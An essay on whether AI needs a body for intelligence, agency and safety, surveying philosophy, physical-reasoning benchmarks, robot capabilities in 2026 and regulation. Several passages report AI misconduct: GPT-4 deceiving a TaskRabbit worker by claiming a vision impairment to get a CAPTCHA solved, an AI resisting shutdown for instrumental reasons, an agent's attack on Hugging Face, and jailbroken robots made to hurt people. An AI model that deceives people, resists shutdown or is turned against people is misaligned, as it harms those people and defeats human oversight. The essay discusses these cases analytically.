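An agent that develops in a simulated world has a body in one sense, since it acts, sees what happens and learns from the result. If this is enough, general intelligence requires interaction but not physical machinery. Oren Etzioni took this position in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. He argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments, because an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and a cheaper one to experiment in. By this standard, a language model that runs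 code, reads the error message and tries again already has the necessary interaction. Brooks would object that simulations leave out physical difficulties such as noisy sensors and slipping wheels. This is a good objection to relying on simulations to train robots, but it doesn't show that a mind couldn't develop in one.

A language model trained only on text is a different case, because its information about the world comes from people who had bodies. Harnad thought that learning a first language this way was impossible. Models have learned to write fluent Chinese from text, so he was wrong about performance, though a defender can still deny that they understand what they write. His zebra example suggests how they could know about things they have never sensed. A reader can learn about zebras from a description, and a model might learn about kitchens in the same way, although the reader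 has seen a horse and the model has sensed nothing. If so, a model can do without a body of its own because it learns from people who had them, and the developmental thesis might be true of human knowledge as a whole but false of each new system that learns from it.

Finally, suppose a robot spends ten years learning in kitchens and workshops, and an engineer then copies its software onto a server with no camera or arms. If the robot could plan a meal or find a flaw in an argument before the move, the copy should be able to do the same, provided it can receive questions and answer them. Dreyfus might reply that a skill exists only in its exercise, but people don't say that a surgeon under anaesthetic has lost the skill. The strong thesis therefore looks wrong. The developmental thesis is unaffected, but it matters much less in practice, because what one robot learned could be copied to a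 million servers.

### What mathematical proofs show

In 2026, systems without bodies solved major problems in mathematics and computer science. In October, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm solves 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed. In December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. A body would have given the model no direct experience of a four-dimensional sphere.

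The proofs refute the strong thesis as a claim about abstract reasoning. No computer could find proofs like these by trying every possible sequence of steps. Something has to pick out the promising ideas, an ability that Dreyfus called zeroing in and thought only an embodied being could have. Dreyfus did accept that computers could deal "brilliantly" with abstract logical relations, and a defender might say that mathematics was therefore always an exception, but finding these proofs required zeroing in too.

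These mathematical results don't show whether the same models understand the physical world. A system might classify four-dimensional spaces correctly and still misjudge whether a mug will slide off a tilted tray. The results also aren't evidence against the broad developmental thesis, since the models learned their mathematics from people.

### Tests of physical reasoning

*Thinking in Space* (Jihan Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested spatial reasoning with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. The questions included how far apart two objects were and which turns would lead from the bed to the door. People scored 79% on average, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45%. The gap was narrower for estimating sizes and distances, which people also find hard. Roughly 70% of the errors analysed were mistakes in spatial reasoning rather than failures to recognise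 objects or understand the question. Reasoning step by step in words didn't help, but making a rough map of the room first improved the model's answers about relative distance by ten percentage points.

*Cambrian-S* (2025) raised a model's score on this test by about 30 points by training it on spatial questions about images and videos, without giving it a body. But other work from 2025 found that models could raise their scores by learning patterns in the questions without watching the videos, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better spatial understanding.

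Another type of test is based on research on babies, who look longer at events that ought to be impossible, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen. Quentin Garrido and colleagues ran a similar test on V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and checked which clip differed more from its predictions. V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one standard set, where guessing would give 50%. The multimodal language models they tried did little better than guessing. On IntPhys 2, a harder set that Meta published in June 2025, most models scored close to 50%, while people were almost perfect.

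V-JEPA learned by watching, without ever touching anything, that objects don't just disappear. This counts against the developmental thesis for at least one basic piece of physical knowledge. The failures on harder scenes could mean that models have to handle objects, or only that they need more and better video, and the tests can't show which. The results are also too old to show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

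### Robot data as the best route

The practical thesis has the most support today. One reason is the amount of information in the physical world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. However, a child who is blind from birth receives none of this visual data and can still become generally intelligent. The comparison also supports training on video, which doesn't require a robot.

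Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) suggests that AI may need little robot data to learn simple tasks. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from under 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, and could then pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. Brooks doubts that this approach will produce skilled hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that video doesn't record what they detect. If he is right, researchers will need robots with a sense of touch to teach AI manual skills, but that wouldn't show whether touch would make AI better at anything else.

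The Chinese government has made embodiment a national priority. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the policy back to May 2023, when Beijing's city government named embodied intelligence as one of several new paths to general AI. Embodied intelligence entered the premier's annual work report in March 2025, and a national grading guide for it has AGI as the final stage. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots and a local industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion).

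Chinese scientists differ in how much importance they give embodiment. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists embodied models as one of three paths to AGI, alongside large models trained on data and emulation of the brain. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that people widely regard it either as an essential path to AGI or as part of what AGI means. If it is part of what AGI means, the strong thesis is true by definition and no experiment could test it.

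Hannas and colleagues list several theoretical advantages of embodiment. Robots should be less prone to making things up because reality constrains them, their supply of data is limited only by the world they work in, and they can share what they learn. The Chinese programme counts simulated bodies as well as physical ones, so much of it is compatible with Etzioni's view that intelligence doesn't need robots. The plans and budgets are good evidence of commitment, but not that the approach will work. The research output CSET counted was also modest. Tsinghua University, the most productive institution, produced 43 papers in almost four years. Hannas and colleagues caution that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that the research may simply produce more useful robots. Their description of language models as having "limited reasoning ability" has held up poorly since December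 2025.

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brooks thinks the term "embodied AI" is "having its moment in the sun". A common complaint is that many of the products are just language models attached to robots. Xialan S02, one of CSET's examples, fits this description well. It is a humanoid robot for offices and shopping malls that can recognise faces and remember where it last saw someone, but its users choose which company's language model it runs. That model was trained to produce language before it was put in a robot, and it could still do so on a laptop.

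Such a robot may be very useful, but it reverses the order Brooks proposed in 1990, which was to start with movement and perception and build up to language. The robot provides evidence for the practical thesis only if training on its experience improves the model. Researchers could test this by training two models with the same computing power, one with robot data and one without, and comparing them on tasks that involve no robot, such as planning a building project or predicting the result of a chemistry experiment.

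## What a body adds to agency

Applied to agency, the claim about embodiment is that a system that can think without a body might still have no goals of its own. Whether a body would make a difference depends on what it takes to be an agent, and philosophers and scientists disagree widely about that. One account treats a chess program as an agent, while another rules out any robot that runs on an ordinary computer.

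### Agency as pursuing goals

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict behaviour. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring by studying its gears, or by assuming that it works as designed and looking at the time it is set for. For people, animals and some machines, a third method, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, works better. We treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's move from its circuits, but we can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

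For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. He argues that a lectern doesn't qualify, because the stance adds no predictive power. We could predict that the lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move.

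Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) described a thing as an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, which makes agency sound like a matter of opinion. By 1981 Dennett held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would know exactly how a broker's fingers would move while ordering 500 shares. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that different movements could have placed the same order.

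A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but points out that it has no concept of heat, since the same device with a different sensor and switch could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a useful test, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways that have no single chemical explanation, so saying that it wants food brings together facts that chemistry leaves separate. Saying that a thermostat wants something does not add this kind of unity, because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

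Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear to hear complaints, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do unchanged, until its internal states can only sensibly be about the heat in this room. On Dennett's account, a body could at most make a system's beliefs more definite by giving it richer sensing and action. But a system can buy fuel without a robot body, and a coding agent has rich connections to its surroundings, since it reads files, runs programs and responds to the results.

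*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test. A system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with cheese to the right 90% of the time and to the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is 70% if it heads right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% if it heads left. If slipperier ice made the mouse slide the wrong way three-quarters of the time, heading left would be better, and a mouse with enough practice would switch. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

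If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in cold rooms. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built something else. Similarly, they say that when an AI learns by trial and error and is then frozen, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't.

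A coding agent built on a language model can adapt even though the model's weights usually stay fixed after training. If a command that used to copy files starts deleting them, the agent can read the result and stop using the command.

Others treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. None of these requires a body. Chai and Railton call a sponge larva a modest agent, along with a robot vacuum that maps a room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty.

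### Agency as keeping oneself going

None of these accounts requires a system's goals to be its own. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde think they should be, and their paper *Defining Agency* (2009) sets three conditions for agency.

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line. A cell makes its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because we find it useful to group them.
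- Asymmetry: the system regulates its interaction with its surroundings, at least some of the time. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver brought the fall about.
- Norms of its own: the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A Parkinson's tremor starts inside the body, but it isn't aimed at anything, so it isn't an action.

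An agent must meet all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual and needs the warmth, but it is not acting as an agent because the mother is doing the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three.

In the formal definition, an individual is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if isolated. The individual is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going. All organisms that have to do this are agents, but Barandiaran and colleagues don't think an agent has to be alive. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, as long as they sustain one another.

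For Barandiaran and colleagues, a system isn't an agent if its goals come entirely from outside it. They say that people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts are joined together and its behaviour suits its designer. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to language models and conclude that a model doesn't produce itself, doesn't generate its own goals and isn't fully the source of its interactions.

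In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) is stricter still, reserving agency for living systems that manufacture themselves. A cell's enzymes help make the rest of the cell, including more enzymes, and the cell dies if this stops. Its first goal, to stay alive, comes from how it is organised. A program doesn't have to do anything to survive, since it can sit in storage for years and then run exactly as before.

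Jaeger argues that putting the program in a robot would not change this, because engineers would still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules connecting them to the software. An artificial agent would have to generate its own hardware to suit its goals, and its design could not strictly separate hardware from software. Jaeger predicts that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory.

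### Five examples

The table applies these definitions to five systems. The verdicts are mostly inferences from what each definition requires, except for those on the thermostat under the first two definitions.

| System | Intentional stance (Dennett) | Adapts its policy (Kenton and colleagues) | Individuality, asymmetry and own norms | Self-manufacture (Jaeger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | Only together with its design process | No | No |
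| Coding agent that works alone for a day | Yes | Yes, if it adapts when its tools behave differently | No | No |
| Robot vacuum | Yes, a simple one | Yes for finding its way, probably not for cleaning | No, though recharging itself comes close | No |
| Humanoid steered by a remote operator | Only together with the operator | Only together with the operator | The operator is an agent, the robot isn't | The operator is an agent, the robot isn't |
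| Data-centre AI that directs people through earpieces | Yes | Yes, if it changes its instructions when people respond differently | Not by itself, but the AI and its staff together might be | The people are agents, the AI isn't |

The humanoid has the most impressive body of the five, but it isn't an agent by itself under any of the definitions. To predict what it will do next, we need to know what its operator believes and wants, and it stops if the connection fails. The coding agent and the data-centre AI have no bodies of their own, but both are agents under the two goal-based definitions. A body is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency under those definitions.

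Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an ‘I’*, argues instead that an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the external world. But Miller accepts that some AI models are already low-level agents, and that a system can be an agent within a limited world such as a simple game. With these concessions, the argument supports the weaker claim that a body would allow a higher level of agency. This may well be true, since a system that can test its predictions on more of the world has more chances to correct them.

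The robot vacuum is a harder case for Barandiaran and colleagues. Its battery powers the wheels, the wheels take it to the dock, and the dock recharges the battery. Each of these processes depends on another and would stop without it, which looks a lot like the network in their definition. They could reply that an agent's own existence has to be at risk. A vacuum with a flat battery stays intact, and its owner can recharge it a year later, but a bacterium that starves dies and can't be revived.

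If that is right, motors and wheels don't give a machine anything to lose. For that, it would have to fall apart unless it kept acting. An industry of robots that made its own spare parts and power would come much closer to this than any single robot. The agency version of the claim then becomes hard to separate from the independence version, because having to maintain itself would give a robot a stake in its actions. Jaeger would probably still not call the industry an agent if its robots ran on ordinary computers.

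Jaeger argues that because a program has no needs, nothing is relevant to it, and so it can't use common sense or cope with badly defined problems. Recent evidence counts against this prediction. AI already does some AI research with only high-level supervision, and research problems are rarely well defined at the start. The claim that such a system's goals are not its own might still be correct, but it doesn't help us much in predicting what the system will do.

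An AI can also behave as if it had something to lose. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) discusses instrumental goals, which are unprogrammed goals that help a system achieve its programmed ones. An AI whose task is to finish a project might resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish the project afterwards. Anyone trying to switch it off would face much the same problem whether or not it wanted to survive for its own sake, which is a good reason to use the goal-based definitions for questions about safety. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues, following Dennett, that if it is useful to explain a system's behaviour by its goals, this is good evidence that the system really is an agent.

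### Advice and action

A different argument for treating embodiment as a break relies on what stands between an AI and the physical world.

1. Software produces information, such as an answer or a recommendation.
2. Information changes the physical world only when a person acts on it.
3. That person can check it first and refuse.
4. A robot moves things itself, so nobody else has to agree.
5. So giving AI a body removes a safeguard that all earlier AI had.

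Jaeger predicts that AI will rely on people "to mediate their effect on the world" for the foreseeable future, which comes close to the second step.

But this step is false. Chai and Railton note that AI systems already make financial trades, drive vehicles and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted directly rather than advising someone else. Even a thermostat turns on the boiler without human approval. Software that runs a chemical plant controls pumps and valves, so it is already an embodied system in the sense used here, although people wouldn't call it a robot.

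The third step is weaker than it looks, because people can only refuse if they understand what they are being asked to do. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes a test in which the Alignment Research Center gave GPT-4 access to a server and a browser. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had suggested using TaskRabbit and had prompted the model to reason about its reply, so the test is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have planned this alone. It does show that a human intermediary is a weak safeguard if the AI can deceive them.

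Calderonio uses the test to introduce an argument that no machine really acts, with or without a body. In Calderonio's example, a fully automated car factory needs a person only to press the start button. When a part is missing, the robots make a substitute that was never in the design. Calderonio says the robots still haven't decided anything, because they are executing a program that somebody else started, whereas an organism can choose not to respond to an input. But language models already refuse some requests, although their developers trained them to. How a process began is also a poor guide to who or what controls it later, since people don't start their own lives either.

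The argument about advice and action is partly right. Software can act directly only on things that people have already connected to it, such as bank accounts and motorised valves. It can't turn a valve that has only a handwheel, free a jammed door or lift a patient out of bed. A general-purpose robot could do these things without anyone first adapting the valve, the door or the bed.

The workers with earpieces could also walk out, while robots controlled by the same AI might carry on. AI needs people's cooperation for many jobs, and each new kind of robot could reduce that number, so AI doesn't switch from advising to acting at any one point. The difference is one of degree unless AI no longer needs people for any of these jobs, in which case it could survive without people.

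### What physical action changes for safety

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many of the risks they list extend those of AI without a body. They even call the term "embodied AI" partly a marketing technique. But they think direct physical harm needs special attention. People can trick language models into ignoring their safeguards, and robots that run on these models have the same weakness. An attacker could exploit this to make a robot run into someone or set off explosives.

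Accidents can happen without an attacker. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one, it would have to be right 99.99% of the time. A thousand such robots would have to be right 99.99999% of the time to make one mistake a day between them. Most mistakes would be trivial, like dropping a towel, but in the care home the paper imagines for 2036, the robots that carry the laundry also hand cups of coffee to frail residents.

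A programmer can often undo a coding agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version, and can test the code before anyone uses it. If a robot breaks someone's hip, nobody can simply undo the injury. Some digital mistakes, such as leaking medical records, are permanent too, so the difference is one of degree. But it is a large difference, because many more of a robot's everyday mistakes would be impossible to undo.

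Speed is another problem. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless car has to avoid accidents in a split second, with no time to consult a person. An AI crosses a real threshold when it has to act faster than a person can respond, because nobody can then approve each action in advance. But this threshold doesn't depend on having a body, since trading software can cross it and a slow parcel-sorting robot might never do so.

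Stopping can also be dangerous. Someone can pause a coding agent on an isolated computer and nothing else happens until they restart it, but a drone falls if someone cuts its power. British drone rules therefore require a drone to be able to return safely to the ground if its systems fail or it loses contact. A robot halfway through lifting a patient would need a similar safeguard. Such machines differ in kind from software whose surroundings can wait, but not from all software. A trading program can keep losing money after it stops if it has open positions.

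Hazards also depend on context. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. A filter that checked only the words would allow the instruction "Put the milk on the table," so the system has to notice the tilt and predict what will happen. Testing in simulation may not be enough, because robots often behave differently in the real world, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

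Software has a milder version of this problem. A command to delete a folder may be safe or disastrous depending on what the folder contains. But a developer can test the command on a copy of the folder, and nobody can make an exact copy of a care home and its residents. This, too, is a difference of degree, since robots meet more hazards that nobody has described to them and their developers have fewer ways to test actions in advance.

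The rules for robots were largely written for more predictable machines. A factory can put a welding arm in a cage, test its few movements and make it stop when someone opens the gate. Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, British and EU rules as they stood in 2025. The international standard ISO 10218 covers risk assessment and stopping functions for industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots in homes and workplaces. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 mentions machines whose behaviour evolves, but it also prohibits machines from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". That limit is hard to apply to a robot sold mainly on its ability to do whatever its owner asks.

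Legislators have already found ways to regulate some machines that operate outside safety cages. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. EU rules require a remote pilot to be responsible for every drone flight, even when the drone navigates by itself. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots in homes will be harder to regulate, because cars at least stay mostly on roads, and it isn't clear who would regulate a home-care robot.

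They also describe the EU's rules on keeping safety records as contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires a year and the AI Act at least six months. This seems a minor problem, since keeping records for a year satisfies both. Certification is a more serious problem, because existing laboratories can test materials and locking mechanisms but not every instruction that a household might give a robot. General-purpose robots differ in kind from caged ones here because of the range of things they can do, and a general-purpose AI on a laptop is difficult to certify for the same reason.

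## What robots can do in late 2026

Robots carry goods around warehouses, inspect cables on the seabed and fold towels for commercial laundries, but each does one kind of work in conditions that suit it. No robot can yet do whatever a household asks. Robots might keep gaining abilities task by task, or they might become able within a short period to do most physical work, including tasks that nobody trained them for. Which of these happens matters most for the independence and growth versions of the claim about embodiment, because an industry without people would need machines for thousands of different jobs.

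### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Many of the leading systems split the work between a slow model and a fast one. If someone tells a humanoid to put a gasket in a bin, the slow model, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images), identifies the gasket and works out what to do with it. The fast model, which is smaller, combines that result with the latest camera images and turns them into movements. New Equipment Digest's *Helix* describes a version of Figure's system in which the fast model sends new commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. A later version, Helix 02, added a small network for balance and coordination. Figure says this network replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

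Two main kinds of trained model serve as a robot's policy, or rule for choosing actions. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model further trained to produce movements. A world-action model builds on a model that generates video, and uses its predictions of what will happen next to produce movements.

Both kinds need examples of movement, which are much scarcer than text. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that there is a "100,000-year data gap" between the two. The most direct remedy is to have a person steer a robot through the same task hundreds of times and train a network to imitate the result. Recording people is cheaper. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers and added 7,200 hours from robots in real homes. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure taught a humanoid to walk to a named place using video of people and no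 robot demonstrations.

Simulation works best for walking. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids walk using learned controllers. He said that training these controllers in simulation was one of several advances behind a sudden improvement over the past couple of years.

### A general AI model in control of an arm

The most impressive recent results on handling objects come from a model with no training on the tasks. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Apple in which Claude Opus 5.5 directly controlled a robot arm. The model looks at images from three cameras, writes code that moves the arm, checks what happened and decides what to do next. Coding agents run the same loop. The software has no ready-made commands for grasping or pushing.

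The general model attempted 12 tabletop tasks nine times each and succeeded in 104 of the 108 trials. Two specialist policies, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison slightly favors the general model, because it could clear the fault when a collision stopped the arm, while a stopped arm ended the trial for the specialists. Without that advantage it succeeded 94 times, still far more than either specialist. Also, Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025 and has since released a newer model.

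The general model is very slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm spent 211 of them waiting for the model's output. The general model took three minutes to put a cube and a banana in a bowl, while both specialists did this in about half a minute and never failed. Bagherieh and colleagues call the approach "not yet practical". But the general model pushed four cubes into a straight row with a spatula in every trial, taking about ten minutes, while neither specialist ever succeeded.

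It also improvised. When a mustard bottle was out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards itself. When a bowl on top of a bin was too wide to grip, it slid a plate against the bin and pushed the bowl onto the plate. A model trained largely on text and images handled objects better than models trained on robots' movements, which is some evidence against Brooks's 1990 view that movement and perception have to come first.

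The model did much worse on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two arms, succeeding only 26% of the time. Bagherieh and colleagues then let it practise each task up to 48 times and save notes and code in a folder. Its success rate rose to 84%, although the model hadn't changed. Even a single attempt at each task, with only general lessons saved, raised the rate to 58%. A smaller model, Haiku 5.5, reached 20% with notes from its own practice and 43% with Opus 5.5's notes. A robot can therefore benefit from another robot's practice just by copying its folder.

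### New tasks and new homes

Specialist policies can handle modest changes to tasks they were trained on. In *WLA³* (2026), a policy succeeded 82% of the time on six training tasks after researchers moved the objects and changed the lighting and background. New tasks and unfamiliar scenes are much harder. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoids that must both walk and handle objects. The policy that did best on new tasks scored 25% on them, compared with 80% on tasks from its training, and no policy averaged more than 15.5% in new scenes.

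*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether policies understand everyday physical situations, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Their success rate was below 20% when something hid or covered the object they needed, and zero when the object was inside something else. Apple's agent, by contrast, couldn't see a yellow block it had to fetch, so it guessed that a mug was hiding it and moved the mug to look. The tests differed, but the results suggest that some of the specialists' failures come from poor reasoning rather than clumsiness.

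The largest test in real homes comes from Figure, which sells the robot it tested. In September 2026 the company rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay and had humanoids running Helix 2.5 tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained the model on the three chores elsewhere, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and it failed if a person stepped in even once for safety.

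The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Without its initial training on recordings of people, the same model succeeded in only 9% of trials. The robots were still slow at some tasks, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an independent evidence review written for Epoch AI in February, rated 14 tasks. Only two, picking varied items in warehouses and navigating underwater, were in full commercial use. Two more were in pilot use. Three, including folding laundry, worked reasonably well in the lab, and the other seven didn't. Cooking simple meals and assembling IKEA furniture came last. In the best furniture demonstration the review found, the robot held the planks while a person did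 all the screwing.

Rivière and Denain attribute the pattern to how forgiving the work is. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouses are easier than homes because owners can arrange a warehouse around the robots. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but speed matters less when a robot can work for 20 hours a day or fold laundry while its owner is out.

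| System | Work | What was new | Success | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 with Apple's software | 12 tabletop tasks | No training on the tasks | 96% | Nearly five minutes per success | The model cleared the arm's faults itself |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Three household chores | Homes and objects, but not chores | 56% | Over five minutes for four towels | Any safety intervention counted as failure |
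| Amazon's Vulcan | Picking and storing goods | Varied goods in a fixed workplace | Probably over 99% | Close to a person's | The robot calls someone when it is stuck |
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins for 24 hours | Very little | 99.4% | 60% of a person's | None |

The speed given for DYNA-1 relative to a person is hard to believe. It folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 100 seconds, and the comparison would mean that a person needs about a minute for each.

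Small tests are another reason for caution. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials. If a robot succeeds in 10 out of 12, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 98%. Larger tests take a lot of labor because someone often has to set up the scene, watch for danger, judge the result and put everything back (*X2Real*, 2026).

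### Moravec's paradox and the missing sense of touch

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is evolutionary, like Brooks's argument in 1990: our brains are so well adapted to movement that we don't notice how difficult it is.

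Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) adds that the paradox comes largely from a shortage of data. Nobody posts instructions on how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. If that is right, the paradox should fade wherever robots can get enough practice. Progress in running fits this explanation well. At Beijing's robot games in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt, though it couldn't stop and crashed into the barrier. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds.

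Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued in 2025 that more data of the usual kind won't do the same for hands.

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already found ways to record them that kept what a listener, viewer or reader needs.
2. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
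4. Video of people's hands leaves touch out.
5. So robots that learn from video won't become dexterous.

To support the third premise, Brooks describes a laboratory film of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles, drops things and takes four times as long. The film shows that people rely on touch, but she still lit the match, and she had no chance to practise with numb fingers. Her performance is therefore weak evidence about a machine that has trained for hundreds of hours without ever having a sense of touch.

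Brooks also pointed to 15 household challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had set for humanoids, such as using a key and cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Within months, a Physical Intelligence robot had completed 11 of them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the robot has no force sensors. Holson thinks it judges the force from how far the knife bends and the bread squashes, which a camera on its wrist shows.

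Apple's agent worked around its gripper's limits in similar ways. It pushed a flat book to the edge of a table so that it could grip the part sticking out. When asked to sort metal brackets by weight, it used a balance scale, whereas a person might have compared them by hand. So a robot can sometimes replace touch with another sensor and make up for a crude gripper with better planning.

The Physical Intelligence robot couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper didn't fit inside, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. It averaged a 52% success rate on the challenges it attempted, with up to nine hours of new data for most of them. A wrist camera won't help a robot find keys in a pocket, a problem Holson says nobody has solved.

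Brooks's argument looks too strong as a claim about what robots can learn to do at all, but it holds up better if limited to how quickly and reliably they can do delicate work. He forecast that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, and that can't be confirmed until 2035.

### When the makers expect a breakthrough

Robot companies tend to expect a general advance soon. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, predicted in September 2026 that robots would have their "GPT-3.5" moment within three to five years. According to Ang (2026), in *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years*, Yao was referring to the model behind the first ChatGPT, which he credits with doing common everyday tasks 80% to 90% of the time. Scientific American reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia told journalists in March 2025 that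 such an advance was "a few-years-away problem". Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) announced "a step-change in generalization" after its model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data.

All three companies have a commercial interest in these claims. AGIBOT sells more humanoids than anyone else and is considering a stock market listing, Nvidia sells the chips, and Physical Intelligence makes the models. This is a reason to give published trial counts more weight than videos, though the forecasts may still be right. Figure, for example, did not report error rates with its four-minute video of a humanoid emptying and refilling a dishwasher.

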